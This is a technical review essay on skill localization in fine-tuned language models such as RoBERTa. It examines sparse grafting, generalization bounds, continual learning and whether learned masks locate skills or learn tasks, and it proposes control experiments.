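Training a random 0.001 percent of the largest model's weights comes within a point of full fine-tuning. The smallest model, about the size of RoBERTa-base, loses just under 2 points at 0.01 percent.

Training only the selected weights requires a much higher learning rate than usual. On SST-2 with Llama-2-7B, the best rate was 0.000001 for full fine-tuning and 0.05 for training a random 0.001 percent of the weights. Earlier studies that found random selection inferior may have used too low a learning rate.

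More training data widens the gap between full fine-tuning and training a random subset of weights. On MultiRC, a reading comprehension task, OPT-1.3b trained on all 27,300 examples scored 81.2 with full fine-tuning and 74.5 when only a random 0.01 percent of its weights were trained. The learned region in RoBERTa-base may therefore still be better than a random one of the same size, but Panigrahi and colleagues didn't retrain a random region for comparison.

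### The loss of out-of-distribution accuracy

The retrained region and the graft differ only in the values of at most 8,500 weights, yet they behave very differently on unfamiliar data.

| Trained on | Tested on | Fully fine-tuned | Graft | Retrained region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | – | 89.5 ± 0.3 | 88.9 ± 1.0 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | – | 81.5 ± 0.7 | 81.2 ± 1.4 |
| QNLI | MNLI, two labels | 65.7 ± 2.6 | 71.8 ± 1.8 | 67.0 ± 2.3 |
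| QNLI | SNLI, two labels | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 80.1 ± 2.9 | 66.4 ± 7.1 |

Panigrahi and colleagues describe the drop from the graft to the retrained region on the inference tasks as 5 percent. That is right for MNLI, but the drop on SNLI is 13.7 points. The graft beat full fine-tuning by 6.1 points on MNLI and 18.0 on SNLI, while the retrained region beat it by only 1.3 and 4.3. With five training samples and spreads this large, neither of the retrained region's gains is distinguishable from zero. Panigrahi and colleagues do not report retraining results for MPQA, the other dataset on which grafts transferred much better than full fine-tuning.

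The graft's advantage on SNLI depends on the values the selected weights reached while the whole network was training, so choosing the right weights is not enough to make a model robust. Retraining only those weights gives a model that scores 2.7 points higher than the graft on QNLI but 13.7 points lower on SNLI.

One possible reason is that the retrained weights have to move further. In the full fine-tune, the selected weights shared the work with millions of others, but in retraining they must do it alone. Suppose a task requires a network's output to rise by 1, and the output rises by the sum of the changes in its trainable weights. Spread over N weights, the change is 1/N for each, and the distance from the starting point is

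√(N × (1/N)²) = 1/√N

Training fewer weights moves the model further from where it started. It ends up 0.01 away with 10,000 trainable weights and 0.1 away with 100. Xu and Zhang prove a related result for linear regression and observe in OPT that sparser random masks give solutions further from the pretrained model.

It is unknown whether this explains the RoBERTa result, because Panigrahi and colleagues do not report how far the retrained weights moved. One test would be to retrain the region with a penalty for moving away from the pretrained values, and another would be to move the retrained weights part of the way back to those values. If either restored the accuracy on SNLI, the distance the weights moved would be the likely cause of the loss.

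### The argument about generalization

Panigrahi and colleagues use the small size of the region to address the old puzzle of why fine-tuning a huge network on a few thousand examples works at all. Classical learning theory puts an upper limit on a model's test error by adding its training error to the largest gap between training and test error that any model of the same kind could have. Since full fine-tuning produces a gap of 12 points on QNLI (100 percent accuracy on the training examples, 88 on the test examples), no limit of this type can be below 12 points, and the usual ones are far higher.

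A model with only about 5,000 trainable weights has much less capacity to memorise its training data. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained only the selected weights, the generalisation gap stayed within about 1 point once the dataset had a few thousand examples.

They also prove a formal bound for the retrained region. It says that the model's test loss exceeds that of the best possible model by at most the sum of three terms. One is a small allowance for rounding the weights, and another is the loss from training only the region instead of the whole network. The third, which they call the variance term, is twice the largest gap between training and test loss, and with probability at least 1 − δ it is no more than

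2√((s log q + log Θ_n + log(1/δ)) / n)

Here s is the number of weights in the region, and q is the number of values each weight can take, such as 2 for one bit or 2³² for an ordinary 32-bit number. Θ_n is the number of different regions the search could return for different training sets of the same task. δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and n is the number of training examples. The logarithms are natural, and the loss lies between 0 and 1.

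The numerator is the logarithm of the number of possible models. There are Θ_n possible regions and q^s ways to fill each one, which gives s log q + log Θ_n. The more possible models there are, the more likely it is that one of them fits the training examples by chance.

For QNLI, s is about 5,000 and n is 8,192. With one bit per weight, s log q is 5,000 × 0.693, or about 3,466. Even if Θ_n and δ contribute nothing, the limit is

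2√(3,466 / 8,192) = 1.30

With 32-bit weights, the bound is 7.4. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot have a gap above 1, so the bound rules out nothing. A slightly sharper version of the same argument lowers the one-bit bound from 1.30 to 0.92, which is hardly more useful. To lower it to 0.12, the full model's actual gap, the region would have to shrink to about 40 one-bit weights or the training set would have to grow to about a million examples. Trained weights would also lose much of their accuracy if each could take only two values, which would increase the rounding term.

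Θ_n raises the limit further. Panigrahi and colleagues argue that it is small because searches on different training sets find largely the same weights, but they do not give a figure for the overlap. Counting every possible region of 5,000 weights would add about 91,000 to the numerator and raise the one-bit limit to 6.8. The true value is probably far lower, but not negligible. Mukherjee and colleagues found that two reinforcement learning runs with different random seeds, in which about 37 percent of the weights changed, shared 60.5 percent of their changed weights, compared with 36.7 percent expected by chance.

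Useful generalization bounds exist for much larger models. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) obtained the first ones for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion weights, by training them in an extremely compressed form. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) extends the approach to models with 70 billion weights. It describes the earlier bounds as loose because counting whole documents as training examples made the sample too small. This problem is worse for the retrained region, which has only 8,192 examples in total.

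The case for grafting therefore depends on the measured gap of 1 point. That gap was measured on one trained model, but the theory depends on the largest gap over all possible settings of the selected weights. Panigrahi and colleagues argue that the trained model's gap should be close to the largest, because training fits the training examples. A more direct test would be to train the selected weights on QNLI sentences with randomly shuffled labels. If 5,000 weights could learn many of those labels, the largest gap would be much bigger than 1 point.

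The argument also explains the sparse model's accuracy better than the full model's. The full model memorises its training data and still scores 0.6 points higher on the QNLI test set than the retrained region, a difference that a small region cannot account for. Extending the bound to the plain graft also requires assuming that the graft fits the training data nearly as well as the retrained region. On QNLI, if both have gaps of about 1 point between training and test accuracy, the graft must be 2 or 3 points worse than the retrained region on the training data.

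### How early the region learns

Panigrahi and colleagues made grafts from checkpoints saved during fine-tuning, using the same mask for all of them. The grafts kept up with the full model early on and then levelled off. The mask came from the checkpoint at which training and test accuracy started to diverge, which was step 500 for SST-2, 2,000 for QNLI and MNLI, and 3,000 for SNLI. The default runs last 16,384 steps for a two-class task and 24,576 for a three-class one, so the divergence began after 3 to 12 percent of training.

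A few thousand weights therefore seem to contribute most of what they can before the network starts to memorise, which fits the sparse models' small generalisation gap. Panigrahi and colleagues connect the result to earlier evidence that SGD learns simple functions first.

The choice of saved version could have produced part of the pattern, though. The search picked weights that reproduced the model's predictions at an early step, so it was unlikely to pick weights that became useful only later. Learning a second mask from the final model and applying it to the same saved versions would show whether those grafts also level off early.

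### Learning tasks one after another

When a network learns tasks in sequence, later training overwrites weights that the earlier tasks depend on. Researchers call the resulting loss catastrophic forgetting, and the attempt to avoid it continual learning. Panigrahi and colleagues use regions to keep the tasks apart:

1. For each task, they fine-tune a separate copy of the model and learn a mask, which gives the task's region.
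2. When the task arrives in the sequence, they train only the weights in its region that no earlier task has used.
3. To answer a question from that task, they start from the pretrained model and insert the trained weights of this task and all earlier ones. Weights that belong to later tasks return to their pretrained values.

They tested this on RoBERTa-base by training on QNLI, AG News and SST-2, in that order, with 4,096 examples per class. The table gives the scores after training on all three. Its last two rows, taken from their other experiments, give the scores of models trained separately for each task.

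| Method | QNLI | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, one model per task | 88.0 | 93.1 | 92.1 |
| Ordinary sequential training | 67.5 | 87.6 | 92.0 |
| Sequential training with regions | 86.5 | 90.8 | 92.5 |
| Retrained region, one per task | 87.4 | 91.2 | 92.2 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one per task | 87.6 | 93.1 | 92.8 |

Ordinary sequential training loses 20.5 points on QNLI, more than half of what the model had learned. Training only the selected regions leaves QNLI at 86.5. Later training cannot cause forgetting, because the model that answers QNLI questions contains only the pretrained weights and the QNLI weights, and neither changes.

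The method's main drawback is that someone has to specify which task each question belongs to so that the right weights can be loaded. Anyone with that information could instead keep a separate small file for each task. The last two rows of the table show that this works at least as well, and LoRA is ahead on all three tasks. Adding the earlier tasks' weights gives no visible benefit on AG News or SST-2.

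Finding each region also requires a full fine-tune and a mask search on the same task, so the procedure takes roughly three training runs per task instead of one. It needs little storage, about 5,000 weights per task plus a record of which task each weight belongs to. With many tasks, however, later regions might run short of suitable weights. The regions draw heavily on LayerNorm, which has fewer than 37,000 weights in the whole network, and each task can use only those that earlier tasks have left free. A sequence of three tasks is too short to show whether this matters. Panigrahi and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and leave open whether grafting could produce a single model that handles all the tasks.

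Newer methods are designed to produce that single model. *Sparse Subspace-to-Expert Sharing for Task-Agnostic Continual Learning* (2026) proposes sorting sparse updates into shared parts and parts unique to one task, and freezing the unique parts when that task ends. As its title indicates, the method is meant for settings where the model gets no label identifying the task.

*Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses language models with a large table of memory slots and updates only the slots that a new fact activates much more than ordinary pretraining text does. After the models learned new facts, their F1 score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general-knowledge questions, fell by 89 percent with full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse updates. LoRA's large drop shows that training few parameters does not by itself prevent forgetting when the same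 weights are used for every task. The sparse method needs a model with memory layers, which RoBERTa and most other language models lack.

Jiang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models*, apply the idea to a small Qwen3 model without special layers. They divide instructions into six types, such as "analysis" and "evaluation", and find the weights with the largest average gradients for each type. A classifier then assigns each training example to the weights for its type. All the updates stay in one model, so the task doesn't have to be specified at test time. After training on 1.4 million instructions, the model averaged 38.9 percent on five tests, though it did not come first on any of them. The average was 26.9 percent before training, 24.2 with full fine-tuning and 38.2 with the best competing method.

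Training randomly selected weights gave an average score of only 26.0, which Jiang and colleagues take as support for their selection rule. But they used the same learning rate, 0.00001, for every method, and Xu and Zhang found that sparse random selections need rates hundreds or thousands of times higher than full fine-tuning does. The random version's scores are close to the untrained model's on most of the tests, so it may have learned very little, in which case the comparison gives no evidence about which weights are best.

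## Whether the mask locates a skill or learns the task

Panigrahi and colleagues describe the selected weights as "responsible for" more than 95 percent of the fine-tuned model's performance, but their experiments show only that the pretrained model performs almost as well as the fine-tuned one once those weights are copied into it. To conclude that the skill is stored there, one has to assume that the fine-tuned model relies on the same weights, that no other small set would do equally well, and that the search found the skill in the fine-tuned weights instead of building it from the labelled examples. The evidence for all three is incomplete.

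### Whether the fine-tuned model relies on the region

A successful graft shows that a region is sufficient for the task, but not that it is necessary, because other weights in the fine-tuned model may have the same effect. Suppose a network answers "Yes" whenever a certain score rises by more than 1, and fine-tuning raises the score by 1.5 through each of two weights, A and B. Grafting either weight alone works. Resetting A to its pretrained value in the fine-tuned model changes no answers, because B still raises the score enough.

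This kind of redundancy is plausible in the RoBERTa models, because the late changes that only raise a model's confidence push it towards answers it already gives.

The test for necessity is the reverse of a graft. One takes the fine-tuned model and resets only the region to its pretrained values:

θ_reset = γ ⊙ θ_pre + (1 − γ) ⊙ θ_ft

On QNLI, the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base scores 88.0 and the pretrained model about 50.7. If resetting the region to its pretrained values lowered the score to 52, the region would account for nearly all of the gain. If the score stayed at 87, the other fine-tuned weights would evidently be enough without it. Panigrahi and colleagues don't report this test.

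A large drop would not be conclusive by itself, because resetting the region might disrupt the model even if its weights had little to do with the task. The other weights adapted to the region's new values during fine-tuning, and the region contains many LayerNorm weights, to which the whole network is sensitive. A fair comparison would also reset a second region of the same size, drawn from the same layers and types of weight, whose weights moved about as far during fine-tuning. Another check would be to reset the QNLI region in the model that Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on eight tasks at once, which should hurt QNLI much more than SST-2 if the region is specific to QNLI.

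The distinction matters for unlearning, the deliberate removal of something a model has learned, which Panigrahi and colleagues mention as a possible application. Resetting a region removes a skill only if the region is necessary for that skill. Research on facts suggests caution. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) found that knowing the layers where a tracing method located a fact in a language model did not help predict the layers where editing the weights changed the fact most successfully.

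### Whether another region would do as well

Panigrahi and colleagues write that the regions found from different training sets for the same task have a "large overlap", but give no figure. Some overlap follows from the set-up. Each search starts from the roughly 850 weights that moved most, and runs that start from the same pretrained weights probably move many of the same weights furthest. The researchers also fixed the random seed for fine-tuning. For RTE and MRPC, the five training samples must be almost the same data, because neither dataset has enough examples to fill even one sample.

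The FISH regions are a better test of uniqueness because the search did not choose them. At the usual graft size, they perform too badly on most tasks to rival the learned graft, but the gap narrows as the grafts get larger. At 1 percent of the weights, the FISH graft scores 91.6 on SST-2 and the learned graft 92.3, although the two regions overlap by only 1.9 percent. On QQP the scores are 75.9 and 78.7, with an overlap of 2.3 percent. On QNLI the FISH graft is still far behind and varies greatly between training samples. So for at least one task, two regions that are about 96 percent different recover nearly the same accuracy.

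This doesn't quite refute uniqueness, because two regions of 850,000 weights with an overlap of 1.9 percent still share about 32,000 weights, nearly four times as many as a 0.01 percent graft contains. Both regions might work because of a small set of the weights they share. Grafting only the shared weights, and then only the FISH weights outside the learned region, would test this.

A more direct experiment would be to repeat the search with the first region's weights excluded from the mask. If a second set of 8,500 weights recovered as much of the gain, the first region would be only one of several, and its location would depend on the search as much as on the model. If the second set did much worse, the claim that the skill has a particular location would be far stronger.

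He and colleagues provide indirect evidence with their 1 percent regions for twelve separately fine-tuned RoBERTa-base models. By the same measure of overlap, most pairs of tasks are below 5 percent, and two random regions of that size would score about 0.5 percent. The few pairs above 10 percent are all among the four sentiment tasks, and in those pairs the selected changes point in almost the same direction. Separate fine-tunes on similar tasks therefore reuse some of the same weights in the same way, more than an arbitrary choice of location would produce. But an overlap of 10 percent means that each region shares only 18 percent of its weights with the other. If the skill had a fixed location, the overlap should be much higher for tasks as close as SST-2 and MR, both of which involve judging whether a film review is positive.

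### Masks that learn a task by themselves

The mask search minimises the loss on labelled examples, just as fine-tuning does, so some of the learning may happen during the search. Experiments on other networks show that choosing which weights to keep unchanged and setting the rest to zero can be enough to learn a task.

*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* builds a mask by comparing a small image classifier before and after training. Applied to the untrained network, the mask keeps the weights that end up large and have the same sign as at the start, and sets the others to zero. This raises the untrained network's accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, from about 10 percent, which is chance, to 80 percent. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the masked network reaches 24 percent. Replacing every remaining weight with a constant of the same sign raises the two scores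 to 86 and 41 percent. The paper's explanation is that the mask mostly zeroes weights that training would have moved towards zero anyway, so masking is a crude form of training.

Those masks came from a network that had already been trained. Later researchers optimised the mask directly. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) reports that a subnetwork of a randomly weighted Wide ResNet-50, a large image classifier, matches the accuracy of a smaller network, ResNet-34, trained on ImageNet. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, did the same for translation, building every layer of a network from a single random weight matrix with a different mask for each layer. The network scored 29.45 and 17.29 on two translation benchmarks in BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches human ones. With pretrained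 embeddings, the scores rose to 34.14 and 25.24, or 98 and 92 percent of those of ordinary trained networks.

The closest precedent for grafting is *How fine can fine-tuning be?* (Radiya-Dixit and Wang, 2020). It kept all of BERT-base's pretrained weights fixed and trained only the task's small output layer and a mask that sets some of the pretrained weights to zero. The table shows the results when the search for a mask started with no weights set to zero. The QQP and MRPC scores are F1.

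| Task | Full fine-tuning | Mask only | Weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.3 | 81.5 | 12.9% |
| QQP | 88.5 | 87.2 | 12.6% |
| QNLI | 91.6 | 89.8 | 10.3% |
| SST-2 | 92.7 | 91.3 | 7.4% |
| MRPC | 90.7 | 91.3 | 1.3% |
| RTE | 67.1 | 68.8 | 1.0% |

The output layer does not explain these scores. On MRPC, training that layer alone produced a model that called every pair a paraphrase.

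Formally, this experiment is a graft in which the second model, whose weights are copied onto the pretrained one, consists entirely of zeros. That model contains no information about any task, yet a mask that copies a tenth of its weights brings BERT within 2 points of full fine-tuning on QNLI. A grafted model's high score is therefore not enough, in general, to show that the skill came from the model that supplied the weights.

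It also suggests that RoBERTa-base has a region that works with the other weights set to zero, although Panigrahi and colleagues found no such region, even when it could include 90 percent of the weights. Radiya-Dixit and Wang kept about 90 percent of the weights for QNLI and lost very little performance, but they used a different model and pretrained rather than fine-tuned values.

This objection applies less to smaller grafts. Radiya-Dixit and Wang set between 1 and 13 percent of the weights to zero. The 1 percent grafts that He and colleagues use are at the low end of that range, but a 0.01 percent graft changes a hundred times fewer weights. Setting a weight to zero is also usually a larger change than fine-tuning makes. None of these papers shows that a mask can teach RoBERTa a task by slightly changing 8,500 weights.

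Radiya-Dixit and Wang also tested whether a mask can learn the task without pretraining. They shuffled the pretrained weights, which keeps their sizes but destroys what the network learned in pretraining, and repeated the search on MRPC. The score fell from 91.3 to 81.2, the same as a model that always answers "paraphrase", so in this set-up the mask learned nothing without a good pretrained network. But grafting always has such a network, so the control doesn't show whether a mask needs the changes made by fine-tuning.

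### What the search could take from the labels

One can count how much a mask is able to record. Choosing s weights out of d takes about s × log₂(e × d / s) bits, where e is 2.718. For 8,500 out of 85 million, that is

8,500 × log₂(27,183) = 8,500 × 14.73, or about 125,000 bits

In the 4096-shot setting, a two-class task has 8,192 training labels, which hold at most 8,192 bits. The labels for AG News, which has four classes, hold at most 32,768 bits. The mask could in principle encode every label of the two-class task fifteen times. With 64 examples per class, that task's labels hold at most 128 bits.

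This count gives the mask's capacity, but the grafts don't use it to memorise the labels. If they did, they would be nearly perfect on the training set, instead of scoring only about 1 point higher on it than on test data. Test accuracy doesn't rule out that the mask learned the task, because a mask can also learn a rule that carries over to new examples, as Radiya-Dixit and Wang's masks did.

Several other facts seem to favour localization but fit both accounts. Random regions fail, but a search that learned the task would also beat a random choice. The search takes only 100 steps, but that may be enough to learn the task, since those steps process 102,400 examples, and Radiya-Dixit and Wang's masks learned MRPC in 345 steps and RTE in 234. The high agreement between the graft and the full fine-tune is better evidence, but it needs a comparison with a second, independent fine-tune, which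 is missing.

The AdamW results are stronger evidence for localization. If the search could build a skill from any weight changes it was given, small grafts should have worked as well on models fine-tuned with AdamW as on the others. They did much worse, so the search evidently relies on something in the fine-tuned model, unless its settings did not suit AdamW.

The best evidence that most of the skill comes from the fine-tuned weights may be in He and colleagues' image experiments. They learned each mask from 64 images per class, which makes 640 images for SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits with ten classes. The 1 percent graft scored 96.3 percent on SVHN, against 97.5 for the full fine-tune. The fine-tuned CLIP models came from an earlier study, which probably trained on far more of the dataset's 600,000 images. The 640 images seem too few to teach a network to read house numbers that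 well, so the mask must have drawn mainly on what was already in the weights. Fine-tuning CLIP on the same 640 images and comparing the scores would test this. The labels used in the search do contribute something. He and colleagues' merged vision models kept improving as they learned the masks from more data, up to 512 images per class, although more data would also help a search that only locates a skill.

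### Different tasks in one model

Panigrahi and colleagues say their eight-task RoBERTa-base model shows a stronger form of localization, because the regions for its tasks hardly overlapped and each graft helped mainly its own task. The exceptions were related tasks. SST-2 and CR shared somewhat more of their regions, as did SNLI and MNLI. The region for MRPC helped with QQP, the other paraphrase task, but the region for QQP did not help with MRPC. The region for QNLI also helped with QQP, presumably because both tasks involve questions.

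Selective grafts don't show that the model has a separate place for each skill. Each search minimised the loss on one task only, so nothing encouraged it to include weights that help the others, and selective grafts would result even if the skills were spread through the network. Separate regions are not unique to grafting either. Radiya-Dixit and Wang's masks, which learned each task by zeroing pretrained weights, also overlapped across tasks little more than chance would produce, at least in the layer they examined.

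Panigrahi and colleagues formed five groups of tasks and, for each group, grafted the regions of all its tasks together. The result kept around 70 percent of the gain on the tasks in the group and related ones, but helped little on unrelated tasks. No search had prepared the regions to work together, so their effects must be largely compatible. Training the mask on the whole group for ten more steps raised the share to about 80 percent. This compatibility is useful for combining skills in one model, whether or not the skills are also stored elsewhere.

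### Experiments that would settle the question

Testing whether the mask search locates a skill in the fine-tuned weights or learns the task itself requires either running the search on weight changes that contain no skill or testing the mask on weights that were not used to find it. Panigrahi and colleagues report none of the following controls.

| Experiment | Expected result if the mask mainly locates the skill | Expected result if the mask mainly learns the task |
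|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the movements within each weight matrix, then search | graft stays near the pretrained model | graft does the task |
| Fine-tune on randomly shuffled labels, then search with the correct ones | graft stays near the pretrained model | graft does the task |
| Fine-tune on 4,096 examples per class, then learn the mask from 64 new ones | graft clearly beats full fine-tuning on 64 examples | graft scores about the same as full fine-tuning on 64 examples |
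| Learn the mask on one fine-tune, then copy the same weights from a second run with another random seed | second graft works nearly as well | second graft does much worse |

For QNLI, the baseline in the third experiment is 77.8, the score RoBERTa-base reached after full fine-tuning on 64 examples per class. The two searches would use the same few labels, so any large advantage would have to come from the fine-tuned weights.

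The last experiment tests whether a skill's location in the weights is specific to the task or only to one training run. Panigrahi and colleagues ran a similar test by applying one mask to several saved versions of a model, but all of them came from the same run, so their weights had largely moved in the same directions.

A rough argument shows that the outcome of the shuffling experiments is uncertain. Suppose that the 17,000 weights whose movements lower the loss most each lower it by about the same amount, and that the sign of every movement is then flipped at random. By the linear estimate that underlies the search, about half of these weights would raise the loss, and the search would leave them out. The other 8,500 or so would still lower it, and they would make a graft of the usual size that is nearly as good as the original. In this simplified case, the search needs to be given only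 which weights matter and how far to move them, because it can get the direction from the labels. Shuffling the movements within a matrix is a harsher test, since it also breaks the link between a weight and the size of its movement. Running both versions would show how much of the result depends on the signs and how much on that link.

A control might fail just because its learning rate was wrong, since the success of a mask search depends heavily on that rate. Radiya-Dixit and Wang's masks for MRPC scored 91.3 at a rate of 0.2, 82.0 at 0.02 and zero at 0.002 or below. A search over shuffled movements that fails at 10^7, the rate Panigrahi and colleagues chose for real ones, might succeed at another, so the control should get the same tuning as the original.
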